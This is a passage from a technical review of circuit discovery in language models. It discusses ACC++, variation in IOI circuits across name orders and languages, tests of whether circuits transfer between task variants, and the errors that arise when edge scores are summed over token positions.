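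Take a head that attends from the final "to" of an IOI prompt to "Mary". Let x_d be the residual stream at "to" (the destination) as the head receives it, and x_s the stream at "Mary" (the source). The head's raw attention score for this pair of tokens is

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s)

where Ω is the product of the head's query and key weight matrices. The sum on the right is the singular value decomposition of Ω, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts. Each part pairs a direction uₖ at the destination with a direction vₖ at the source, and σₖ is the strength of the pair. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. One can think of them as channels, because the head attends strongly when the destination has a large component along uₖ and the source has a matching one along vₖ.

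Since x_d is a sum of outputs from earlier components, ACC++ can split it further. It projects each component's output onto each direction uₖ, and each projection is a candidate signal. The candidates at the destination add up exactly to the raw score. ACC++ splits the streams at the source tokens in the same way, using the directions vₖ.

A softmax then turns the raw scores for all available tokens into weights that add up to 1. Raising every token's score equally has no effect on the weights, so a signal matters only if it raises the score for "Mary" more than the scores for the other tokens. ACC++ ranks the candidate signals by their contribution to the final weight, using integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG. It removes the top-ranked signal, recomputes the weight, and continues until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.

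For IOI in English, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, or about 0.18 for 14 tokens. Suppose the head's attention weight on "Mary" starts at 0.70 and falls to 0.41, 0.23 and then 0.15 as ACC++ removes three signals one at a time. ACC++ stops there because 0.15 is below the threshold, so the head has three incoming edges on the destination side.

ACC++ starts its trace from the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer. Whenever it finds that another attention head sent a signal, it repeats the procedure for that head, until there is nothing left to trace. The trace stops at MLP blocks, because ACC++ does not look for what caused their output. In GPT-2 small, the average IOI circuit has 154 edges. These are circuits in a narrower sense than is usual in this field, because the criterion is whether their signals account for the attention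 weights. However, Franco and colleagues show that ablating some of these signals affects the model's performance on IOI.

### Name order in one model, surface wording in another

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts from 15 wordings and two orders of names, with 100 prompts for each combination. ABBA prompts name the indirect object first ("Mary and John ... John gave ... to"), and BABA prompts name the subject first ("John and Mary ... John gave ... to"). They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model completed correctly, and grouped the circuits by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index. They computed this distance over pairs of an edge and a direction, so two circuits that share an edge can still differ in the directions it uses.

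A distance that included token positions would separate the two name orders even if the model did exactly the same thing in both, because Mary is the second word in the ABBA prompt and the fourth in the BABA prompt. ACC++ traces each component at a particular token, but for GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues count 156 possible components (144 heads and 12 MLP blocks), 10,296 possible edges and 658,944 combinations of an edge with one of 64 directions. These totals don't count each token position separately, so the distance ignores positions.

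Even without positions, the circuits of GPT-2 small split cleanly into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, with no clear subgroups for the 15 wordings. The circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, instead form many smaller clusters that follow the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model, ABBA and BABA circuits tend to separate, but the boundary is blurred, and several clusters mix both orders and different wordings. Whether a particular rewording matters therefore depends on the model, and a result for GPT-2 small may not hold even for another model of its size.

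Circuits in different clusters can still differ only slightly. Franco and colleagues compared typical Pythia circuits for two wordings, in which people are either "working at" a place or "commuting to" it. The two circuits are highly similar and use many of the same heads in the same way. One difference is that head 4.5 is also active at the second "to" in the "commuting to" prompt, perhaps because the model has to tell the two occurrences of "to" apart.

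The level of detail also affects how different the templates look. Franco and colleagues repeated the clustering with components alone and with edges alone. Components separated the templates least well, edges did better, and combinations of edges and directions did best. Rewording a task may leave the list of heads and MLP blocks mostly unchanged while changing how information passes between them.

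### What head 9.9 receives

Head 9.9, one of the Name Mover Heads, appears in GPT-2 small's circuits for both name orders. To see whether it works the same way in both, Franco and colleagues took the most typical circuit from each cluster, the one with the smallest average distance to the rest. They added up all the signals each head receives at the destination and compared the sums by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

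Many heads receive much the same signals in the ABBA and BABA circuits. The signals for head 5.9, for example, match almost perfectly. For head 9.9, however, the similarity is negative at the destination and close to zero at the source. An analysis that only listed components would count head 9.9 as common to both circuits and miss this difference. It could also miss similarities between different heads. Head 3.2 in the BABA circuit receives nearly the same destination signals as head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit, so the two may be doing similar work.

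Franco and colleagues then labelled the signals by collecting the passages of ordinary text and code in which each signal is strongest and having a language model describe what those passages have in common. The typical BABA prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6, one of the S-Inhibition Heads, writes a matching signal at the final "to", which leads head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly".

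In the ABBA prompt, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name of the pair, so that signal would favour the wrong person. Head 9.9 instead receives signals with vaguer labels, which describe tokens that complete a sequence or that repeat or mirror something earlier. Both circuits also use a signal that marks names as proper nouns. MLP blocks 0, 1, 2, 7 and 8 write this signal at the correct name, which helps heads 9.9 and 10.0 attend to that name.

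The labels are less certain than the cosine similarities. The passages where the "second item" signal is strongest are mostly code and formulas in which y follows x or a 2 follows a 1. This makes the label plausible, but connecting these passages with Jack and Kelly still takes some interpretation. In an automatic check on a larger sample, 63% of labels for GPT-2 small's signals distinguished the strongest passages from random ones, compared with 50% for Pythia-160M and 31% for Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. The finding that head 9.9 receives different input in the two typical circuits does not depend on any label, though the detailed account of each mechanism comes from one prompt per order.

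### The same task in four languages

Translation changes nearly every word of a prompt. Franco and colleagues wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using four wordings and both name orders in each language. They traced the circuits for these prompts in mGPT, a multilingual model, and in Gemma-2 2B. In both models, most of the heads and MLP blocks in the circuits are the same across all four languages.

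In mGPT, circuits group first by name order and then by language. Changing the name order of an English prompt from ABBA to BABA therefore changes the circuit more than translating the prompt into French does. Gemma's circuits group by language, not by name order. Its English circuits also did not divide sharply by template.

Spanish and Portuguese circuits mix more than those of other languages in mGPT, which led Franco and colleagues to compare circuit distances with a database of differences between languages. The average distance between circuits correlates with differences in syntax (0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma) and with distance in the language family tree (0.88 and 0.84). But the four languages make only six pairs, three between English and a Romance language and three between two Romance languages, so a gap between English and the rest could produce most of the correlation. In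 Gemma, four other measures of difference, including phonology and geography, showed no significant correlation.

### Why paraphrased datasets can still give similar circuits

These results seem to conflict with those of Méloux and colleagues, who found a mean overlap of 0.799 under paraphrasing, close to the 0.790 for fresh datasets. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of that work for the claim that paraphrases can lead to dramatically different circuits, but the 2026 averages do not support that claim.

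The two averages do not cover the same tasks. Méloux and colleagues left subject-verb agreement out of the paraphrase test because its prompts were too simple to paraphrase. Without that task, the average for fresh datasets falls to 0.75, and their average circuit error falls from 0.30 to 0.16, close to the 0.15 for paraphrases. So on IOI and Greater-Than, paraphrasing changed the circuits no more than fresh datasets did, and perhaps slightly less.

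The omission matters for any comparison with Wu and colleagues, who found their sharpest split on agreement. Their templates had relative clauses and other phrases that varied the distance between noun and verb. Méloux and colleagues' agreement prompts contrasted only singular and plural nouns, so there was little to rearrange.

Another reason for the disagreement is that Méloux and colleagues found one circuit per dataset, not per prompt. Suppose every prompt from one template gives the same 60-edge circuit, every prompt from a second template gives a different 60-edge circuit, and the two circuits share 20 edges. Their Jaccard index is 20/100, or 0.2. But two large datasets that each contain equal numbers of prompts from both templates have nearly the same average edge scores. The circuits for these datasets are therefore nearly the same, with an index close to 1, even though prompts from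 different templates still give different circuits.

Averaging over prompts only removes these differences if each dataset contains the same mix. When each dataset has its own version of the task, the differences can remain. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts for each variant and still found that circuits for different variants differed in structure. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the results of Franco and colleagues suggest that the mix of name orders is what matters. Paraphrases that keep this mix should change the circuit little, which would fit the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found.

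Their circuits were also much smaller, with 7 to 21 edges in the runs on IOI and Greater-Than, compared with hundreds or thousands in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Circuits that small contain only the strongest edges, and templates may agree on those while differing in the many weaker ones. No one has yet compared the methods on the same prompts at the same circuit size, so it is hard to say how much each of these differences contributes.

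A test with larger models supports the view that the kind of rewording matters. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that rate text, for example by scoring its grammatical acceptability from 1 to 5. It compares the circuits for original and paraphrased prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The milder paraphrase rewords only the instruction, changing a question about how acceptable a sentence is into a request to rate its acceptability.

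With this change, the 200 strongest edges in Qwen overlapped with the original ones by 74.9% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Circuits from two halves of the original data overlapped by only 65% to 70%, and random circuits by less than 5%. The halves can overlap less because each has fewer prompts, which makes its scores noisier. A stronger paraphrase, which also renamed the labels that mark the parts of the prompt, reduced the overlap to between 38.8% and 55.7% of edges in one set of comparisons. Components again changed less than the connections between them, with an overlap above 45% in every comparison.

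## Does a circuit found on one version of a task explain the others?

Two circuits can share few edges and still work on each other's prompts, so overlap alone doesn't show whether a circuit for one version of a task explains how the model handles another. The direct test is transfer, which measures the faithfulness of one version's circuit on prompts from the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this test across their word-frequency bands, and they point out that Franco and colleagues did not run it on their ABBA and BABA circuits.

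### Prompts that should defeat the IOI circuit

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose prompts on which the 2022 IOI circuit in GPT-2 small should fail. In outline, that circuit finds the names in the sentence, discounts any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. In the DoubleIO version, they put "Mary was happy" between the two halves of an ordinary prompt, so both names occur twice and none is left. In TripleIO, another sentence mentions Mary a third time.

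The original circuit was tested on 200 prompts of each kind. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, without subtracting a baseline.

| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model does worse on the new prompts but still gives Mary a higher probability than John. On DoubleIO, its logit difference corresponds to a probability of about 89% for Mary if she and John are the only options. The circuit's performance barely drops, and on TripleIO it favours the right answer far more strongly than the full model does.

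Nainani and colleagues traced this result to the test itself. On ordinary prompts John is the only repeated name, so the circuit contains paths into the Duplicate Token Heads only from the second "John". The paths from the second "Mary" are outside the circuit, so the test overwrites them with averages, which removes the evidence that Mary is repeated too. The S-Inhibition Heads then receive a signal about John only and steer the Name Movers away from him. In the full model, S-Inhibition Head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after the label for the second mention of the subject. The full model does not work this way, so a score above 1 here is a failure of faithfulness.

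They then used path patching to look for circuits that do describe the model on the new prompts, and found the same heads and no important new ones. The DoubleIO circuit has all 26 heads and 110 edges of the original, plus 10 edges that carry information from the second "Mary". The TripleIO circuit has 20 extra edges. With the added edges, the S-Inhibition Heads also partly suppress Mary, which lowers the ratios to 0.77 and 0.79.

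This is good evidence that GPT-2 small reuses the heads. The edge overlaps of 92% and 85% are less informative, because Nainani and colleagues built the new circuits by adding to the old one. The heads also behave differently on some prompts. On DoubleIO, the model's logit difference is about 2.8 when Mary comes first and 1.2 when John does. Nainani and colleagues link this gap to head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name appears first. This fits the split by name order that Franco and colleagues later found in the same model.

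### Ordinary prompts on which circuits fail

A circuit can also fail without any change of template. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases among ordinary prompts for three published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than and the one for completing Python documentation. For each circuit they sampled a million pairs of a clean and a corrupted prompt and ranked the pairs by the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit. These are the results when they matched corrupted prompts to clean ones in the same way as the original datasets:

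| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

The Greater-Than circuit matches the model well. The IOI circuit is close to the model on most prompts but badly wrong on a few that look normal. In one of these, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the next word should name the person Jacob gives a necklace to. The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" and gives it several hundred times the probability of any other token.

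Seven of the ten worst IOI prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, although these are only two of the eight objects in the dataset. Under the usual account of the circuit, there is no reason for the object to matter. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they did not identify any. When they allowed the corrupted prompt to have a different place and object from the clean one, the mean divergence for IOI rose to 5.15.

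Random sampling can put an upper bound on how common bad cases are, though it cannot find the true worst case. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,282 independent draws are enough for the sample's 96th percentile to be at least as high as the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. An average faithfulness score gives no comparable bound.

### 136 pairs of task variants

In the largest test of transfer so far, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and completes "Box D contains the". In sequence completion, it continues a repeated series of names. Each variant keeps the rule of its task but changes the complexity (three people instead of two), the syntax (another name order or another way of asking) or the domain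 ("Person X" instead of a name).

Rai and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each variant of a task, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit. They compared only variants that differ in a single respect, and tested each circuit on 200 new prompts from the other variant. They had 136 pairs after excluding tasks a model could not do and one pair with unusable scores.

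Let f(C, D) be the faithfulness of circuit C on test prompts D. A transfer from variant i to variant j fails if

f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ) > max(εᵢ, εⱼ)

The left side is how much lower the foreign circuit's faithfulness is than the native circuit's on the same prompts. The right side, ε, is the noise floor. To estimate it for one variant, Rai and colleagues resampled its 200 test prompts twice with replacement, measured the native circuit's faithfulness on both samples and took the difference. They did this 2,000 times and set ε at the 95th percentile of the differences. The median floor is 0.056. At that floor, if the native circuit scores 0.90, a foreign circuit fails if it scores less than 0.844.

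| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer in both directions, 16 in only one and 4 in neither.

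The table also does not distinguish small failures from large ones. Both one-way results for addition come from shortfalls of about 0.03, which exceed the floor only because scores on that task vary little. Circuits for three wordings of the same addition question all scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on one another's prompts, so they are interchangeable for practical purposes.

The noise floor accounts only for the choice of test prompts, with the circuits held fixed. A different set of discovery prompts would have produced somewhat different circuits, and some of the failures may come from this rather than from the change of variant. The overlaps between circuits also suggest this. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's data have a Jaccard index of only 0.58, partly because each half has fewer prompts. Between variants, the median index is 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55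 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that transfer in neither direction. Two random sets of edges of this size would have an index of 0.026.

### What a one-way transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for the 86 one-way pairs. One variant's mechanism may contain the other's, or the two may be distinct but partly overlap. The two-person and three-person versions of IOI in Llama look like the first case. The three-person circuit scores 0.98 on two-person prompts, higher than the two-person circuit's 0.90. The two-person circuit scores only 0.57 on three-person prompts, compared with 0.98 for the three-person circuit. Presumably the harder, three-person version needs everything the two-person version needs, and more.

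But one circuit can also simply be better than the other. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on BABA prompts beats the native circuits of several other variants on their own ground:

| Test prompts | BABA circuit | Native circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sentence about Mary | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Passive voice | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Three people | 0.68 | 0.56 |

EAP-IG evidently did not find the best 5% of edges for these variants. When a discovery method finds a good circuit on one variant and a poor one on another, only the good circuit transfers, even if the model handles both variants in the same way.

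Another weakness of the criterion is that it penalises only scores that are too low. The IOI circuit's ratio of 2.59 on TripleIO would count as a successful transfer, although the circuit was behaving quite unlike the model. This matters in practice because about 15% of all the faithfulness scores that Rai and colleagues report are below 0 or above 1. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for evaluating circuits, uses a more cautious criterion. It divides a circuit's score on each variant by its score on the original data, and counts the circuit as robust if these ratios stay near 1.

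### Pairs that fail in both directions

Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction as their best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of these are weak cases, because one of the two circuits still scores above 0.9 on the other's task. In Qwen, for example, a circuit found on questions about the eighth item in a list scores 0.96 on questions about the third item. This counts as a failure because the circuit found on third-item questions scores 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to 1, the score that matches the full model's behaviour.

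In the other four pairs, both foreign circuits score below 0.8. One pair involves entity binding in Llama. The other three come from replacing the names in IOI with "Person X" and "Person Y" in each of the three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on the name version scores 0.56 on the letter version, compared with 0.83 for the native circuit. The circuit found on the letter version scores 0.60 on the name version, compared with 0.73. Rai and colleagues repeated this test with exact patching instead of EAP-IG. The native circuits improved to 0.90 and 0.94, but the foreign ones still reached only 0.62 and 0.65.

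So this failure doesn't depend on an approximate method or on a single model. It may happen because the letter prompts end in "Person", which also comes right before both candidates earlier in the prompt. The model could look up what followed "Person" before, which it can't do with ordinary names. Rai and colleagues did not trace the two circuits in enough detail to confirm or rule this out.

One of their IOI variants nearly replicates the 2024 work. It adds a clause in which Mary is talking on the phone, so both names occur twice, as in DoubleIO. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the ordinary circuit scores 0.95 on these prompts, and the circuit found on these prompts scores 0.94 on ordinary ones. Each does at least as well as the circuit found on the prompts being tested. This supports Nainani and colleagues' finding. S2 Hacking is unlikely to explain these scores, because the corrupted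 prompts differ only in the second "John", so ablation leaves the information about the second "Mary" in place.

With EAP-IG, the same pair transfers in only one direction in GPT-2 small. In Llama, the ordinary circuit scores 0.83 on the longer prompts, well below the native circuit's 0.98. Nainani and colleagues' optimistic result therefore holds for the model and kind of prompt they tested, but not for a larger model or for prompts that use letters instead of names.

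### The first box and the eighth

Entity binding shows the most striking asymmetry. Rai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lists of eight objects in eight boxes and made eight variants of the task, each always asking about the box at a different position in the list. This table gives the faithfulness of four of the eight circuits.

| Circuit found on | Tested on 1st | 4th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
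| 1st position | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 4th position | 1.35 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 7th position | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 8th position | 1.22 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

On questions about the eighth box, the circuit found on those questions scores 0.93, while the circuit for the first box scores only 0.27. That is about as low as a circuit would score on an unrelated task, since a circuit for entity binding scores 0.26 on sequence completion in the same model. (In their main text, Rai and colleagues give 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but their full results give 0.80.)

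In the other direction, the circuit for the eighth box scores 1.22 on questions about the first. This counts as a transfer, though 1.22 is no closer to 1 than the native circuit's 0.80. The edges of the two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.41, compared with 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions. Most of the loss in transfer occurs at the very end of the list, since the circuit for the first box still scores 0.68 on the seventh. Rai and colleagues instead describe transfer as weakening steadily with distance.

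*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) may explain why the position matters. The paper examines how nine models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, retrieve an item from a list of this kind, and it distinguishes three mechanisms. A positional mechanism retrieves the answer by its place in the list, such as the second pair. A lexical mechanism finds the pair that contains the word in the question. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer's token.

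To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which each mechanism leads to a different answer. The first prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the first. If the copied vector stands for "the second pair", the model answers "jam", because Joe and jam are second in the first prompt. If it stands for "Ann's pair", the answer is "ale". If it points to "pie", the answer is "pie", and if the copy has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

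In lists of 20 pairs, the positional mechanism determines the answer almost alone at the beginning and end. In the middle it accounts for only about 20% of answers, because the position signal is too blurred to pick out one pair, and the other two mechanisms have more influence. Which of the two dominates depends on word order. In Rai and colleagues' prompts the object comes before its box, so a model that passes information only forwards cannot store the box at the object's token. The reflexive mechanism should therefore be the main alternative in these prompts.

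This explains why circuits for the middle of a list might fail at the end. It doesn't explain why the circuit for the first box fails on the eighth, because the positional mechanism is strong at both ends. Perhaps the model marks the first and last places in a list with different edges, but neither group tested this.

The three mechanisms also operate at the same time, and their contributions roughly add up. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a simple formula that combines all three with weights that depend on position. Its predictions for Gemma-2-2B had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual output, where 1 is a perfect match. The positional mechanism alone reached 0.44, which is worse than guessing evenly among all the items. Changing the variant may therefore only shift the balance between mechanisms that are always present, and the cut-off at 5% of edges can make that shift look larger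 than it is.

### One circuit from two tasks

If prompts rely on different mechanisms, a circuit found on a mixed dataset might fail on some of them. Rai and colleagues tested this with the clearest mixture they could make, 300 prompts from each of two tasks. They found one circuit for the whole dataset and tested it on each task separately. The results for addition and entity binding in Llama are typical.

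| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither the addition circuit nor the entity-binding circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone. Its edges show that it is essentially a combination of the two. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% are only in the one for addition, 55% are only in the one for entity binding, and 2% are in neither.

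Averaging makes this outcome likely. An edge that matters only for addition loses half its average score in the mixture but still ranks far above the thousands of edges that matter for neither task. A large enough circuit can therefore include the strongest edges of both tasks.

EAP-IG gave the same pattern for all ten combinations of tasks and models that Rai and colleagues tried. For example, in GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scores −0.47 on IOI, while the mixed circuit scores 0.63 on both tasks. The two tasks don't need equal shares of the prompts. Once IOI made up 30% of them, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as the circuit found on IOI alone. Exact patching, which they could run only on GPT-2 small, also produced a mixed circuit that worked on both tasks. With plain EAP, two of nine combinations did not follow the pattern. In one of them, the mixed circuit scored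 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so a mixture can also produce a circuit that works on just one of its tasks.

High faithfulness therefore can't show that a model uses a single mechanism. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its two good scores couldn't tell that it came from two unrelated tasks. A dataset for what looks like one task may also mix mechanisms. For example, the standard IOI dataset pools ABBA and BABA prompts, and Franco and colleagues report that GPT-2 small has different circuits for the two. Two-way transfer has the same limitation, because two circuits that each combine the same two mechanisms will work on each other's prompts. Rai and colleagues therefore propose clustering prompts before circuit discovery.

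### Do shared components mean a shared mechanism?

Nainani and colleagues treat the reuse of all 26 heads as a sign that the IOI circuit is general. That argument is stronger if the same heads would not appear in the circuit for just any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines this question in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that include IOI, addition, Boolean logic and two sets of school science questions.

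They ask whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that most of it recurs from prompt to prompt, and whether it is specific, meaning that it matters more for its own task than for others. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these sets. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's own set that the task's circuit covers. To measure specificity, they set all components in a circuit to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy:

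specificity gap = (loss on task A without A's circuit) − (average loss on task A without another task's circuit)

They repeated the analysis on individual MLP neurons instead of whole components. They also used a second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradients in attribution patching with a different backward signal.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
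|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of components are consistent across prompts but barely specific to their task. Removing the circuit for addition harms performance on science questions about as much as removing the circuit for science questions does. Removing a circuit of neurons harms performance on its own task more than on others, except on IOI, where accuracy doesn't change. But few of the same neurons recur from one prompt to the next.

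The lack of specificity is largely due to MLP blocks. Under EAP-IG, circuits for different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56, and in the two Gemma models 93.5% and 98.5% of their components are MLP blocks. A circuit made up of a tenth of Gemma-2-2B's 234 components has 23, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks, so a typical circuit contains most of them. Setting that many to zero would probably ruin the model's performance on almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by the circuits of all six tasks are MLP blocks.

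This is compatible with the poor transfer between tasks that Rai and colleagues found. Li and Subramani remove a circuit and run the rest of the model, which tests whether the circuit's components are necessary. Rai and colleagues keep only the circuit, which tests whether it is sufficient, and they select edges rather than whole components. Two tasks can need the same MLP blocks but rely on different connections between them.

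The 2022 IOI circuit contains no MLP blocks, so the objection only partly applies to it, but attention heads can also serve several tasks. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study of GPT-2 Medium by Merullo and colleagues, in which the circuit for naming an object's colour shared 78% of its attention heads with the IOI circuit. Both tasks require the model to pick one of several items it has already read. We could therefore expect the same heads to take part in DoubleIO, and we learn more about how the model handles a second "Mary" from the 10 added edges than from the 26 reused heads.

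## What is lost when scores are added up over token positions?

Nainani and colleagues could identify the ten extra edges for DoubleIO because they kept token positions separate in their circuits. Without positions, most of these edges from the second "Mary" would coincide with existing edges from the second "John", and the two circuits would look almost identical.

Most automated methods lose the distinction between token positions. EAP scores each edge at every position, but adds up those scores before selecting edges. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) describe two errors this sum can cause, measure how often it changes the rankings, and propose a method that keeps positions separate even when prompts differ in length.

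### Cancelled and inflated scores

Haklay and colleagues illustrate the first error, cancellation, with three edges and two positions:

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | −10 | 12 | 2 |

Edge A has by far the largest effect at either position, but it comes last in the ranking because its two scores have opposite signs. A circuit of one or two edges would leave it out.

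The second error is overestimation, where several small effects outrank a single larger one:

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Edge D has the largest score at any single position but again ranks last when the scores are summed. This happens more easily with longer prompts. Over 30 tokens, an edge that scores only 0.1 at each position totals 3.

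It is debatable whether these sums are wrong. If EAP's linear approximation holds, corrupting edge A at both positions leaves the metric unchanged because the two effects offset each other. If the edge must be kept or dropped at every position together, dropping it therefore doesn't hurt the circuit's score on the metric. But the circuit then omits an edge that strongly affects the answer at two tokens. The approximation may also fail for effects this large, in which case they would not cancel in the model itself.

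Similarly, edge E has a larger total effect than edge D, but the circuit must keep E at both positions to get that effect. E therefore contributes 1.5 per position, while D contributes 2 at a single position. This makes overestimation mainly a problem when the goal is a small circuit.

Small effects at many positions can matter a great deal. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the attention heads of layer 18 in one model did not stand out when patching focused on the last token. When each layer was patched at all 34 token positions at once, layer 18 became a major contributor, which a search for large effects at single positions would have missed.

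### How much the ranking depends on the sum

To measure both errors, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI in three ways. Let Sₜ(e, x) be the EAP score of edge e at position t of prompt x. The three totals are

absolute total = Σₓ Σₜ |Sₜ(e, x)|

signed total = Σₓ |Σₜ Sₜ(e, x)|

peak total = Σₓ maxₜ |Sₜ(e, x)|

Scores with opposite signs at different positions in a prompt can cancel in the signed total but not in the absolute total, so a difference between these two rankings reveals cancellation. The peak total counts only the strongest position in each prompt, so comparing it with the absolute total shows which edges rank high because they are active at many positions.

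For each comparison, Haklay and colleagues took the top edges from both rankings and calculated the share of one list that is missing from the other. As a control, they applied the same ranking rule to three subsets of the data and compared the results.

| Edges kept | Signed vs. absolute | Control | Peak vs. absolute | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
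| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

In a graph of 32,491 edges, the top 1% is about 325 edges. Ranking edges by the signed total instead of the absolute total would replace about 56 of them, while changing the data subset would replace about 13. The Jaccard index between the original and new sets would be roughly 0.71 and 0.92, respectively. The order of the top edges changes too. Within the top 1%, the rank correlation is 0.76 between the signed and absolute totals and 0.77 between the peak and absolute totals, compared with more than 0.98 in the controls.

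So how the scores are added up has a larger effect here than which prompts are sampled. The experiment does not show which ranking is best, because Haklay and colleagues did not build circuits from the three rankings and test them. The absolute total avoids cancellation, but it is not a neutral standard, because it favours edges with many small effects even more than the signed total does.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked for cancellation, using their copying task in five Pythia models. They calculated EAP-IG scores separately for each position and found that opposite signs cancel 7% to 13% of the total absolute score when the scores are summed. This range is not directly comparable with the 17.1%, which is a share of the top edges. Their task also leaves less room for cancellation, because only five positions have any score and 64% to 74% of the total is at the position where the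 model makes its prediction.

### Edges that cross from one token to another

One remedy is to skip the sum and treat each Sₜ as the score of a separate edge, which gives every component one node per token position. However, the resulting graph has no edges between positions, because EAP calculates Sₜ as (z′ᵤ,ₜ − zᵤ,ₜ) · ∇ᵥ,ₜM(x), where the output of component u and the input of component v both belong to position t. This is correct for the residual stream, where whatever a component writes at one token stays at that token, but information can move between tokens only through attention heads.

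In a graph without positions, this step takes place inside a single node, head 9.9, which receives information about Mary and sends her name to the output. Once each position has its own copy of head 9.9, the copies at "Mary" and at the final "to" are different nodes. The formula provides no edge between them, so the graph would have no route for the name to reach the end of the prompt.

Haklay and colleagues' method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), adds these crossing edges. It starts from the output of one head at position t:

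zₜ = W_O Σₛ aₜₛ vₛ

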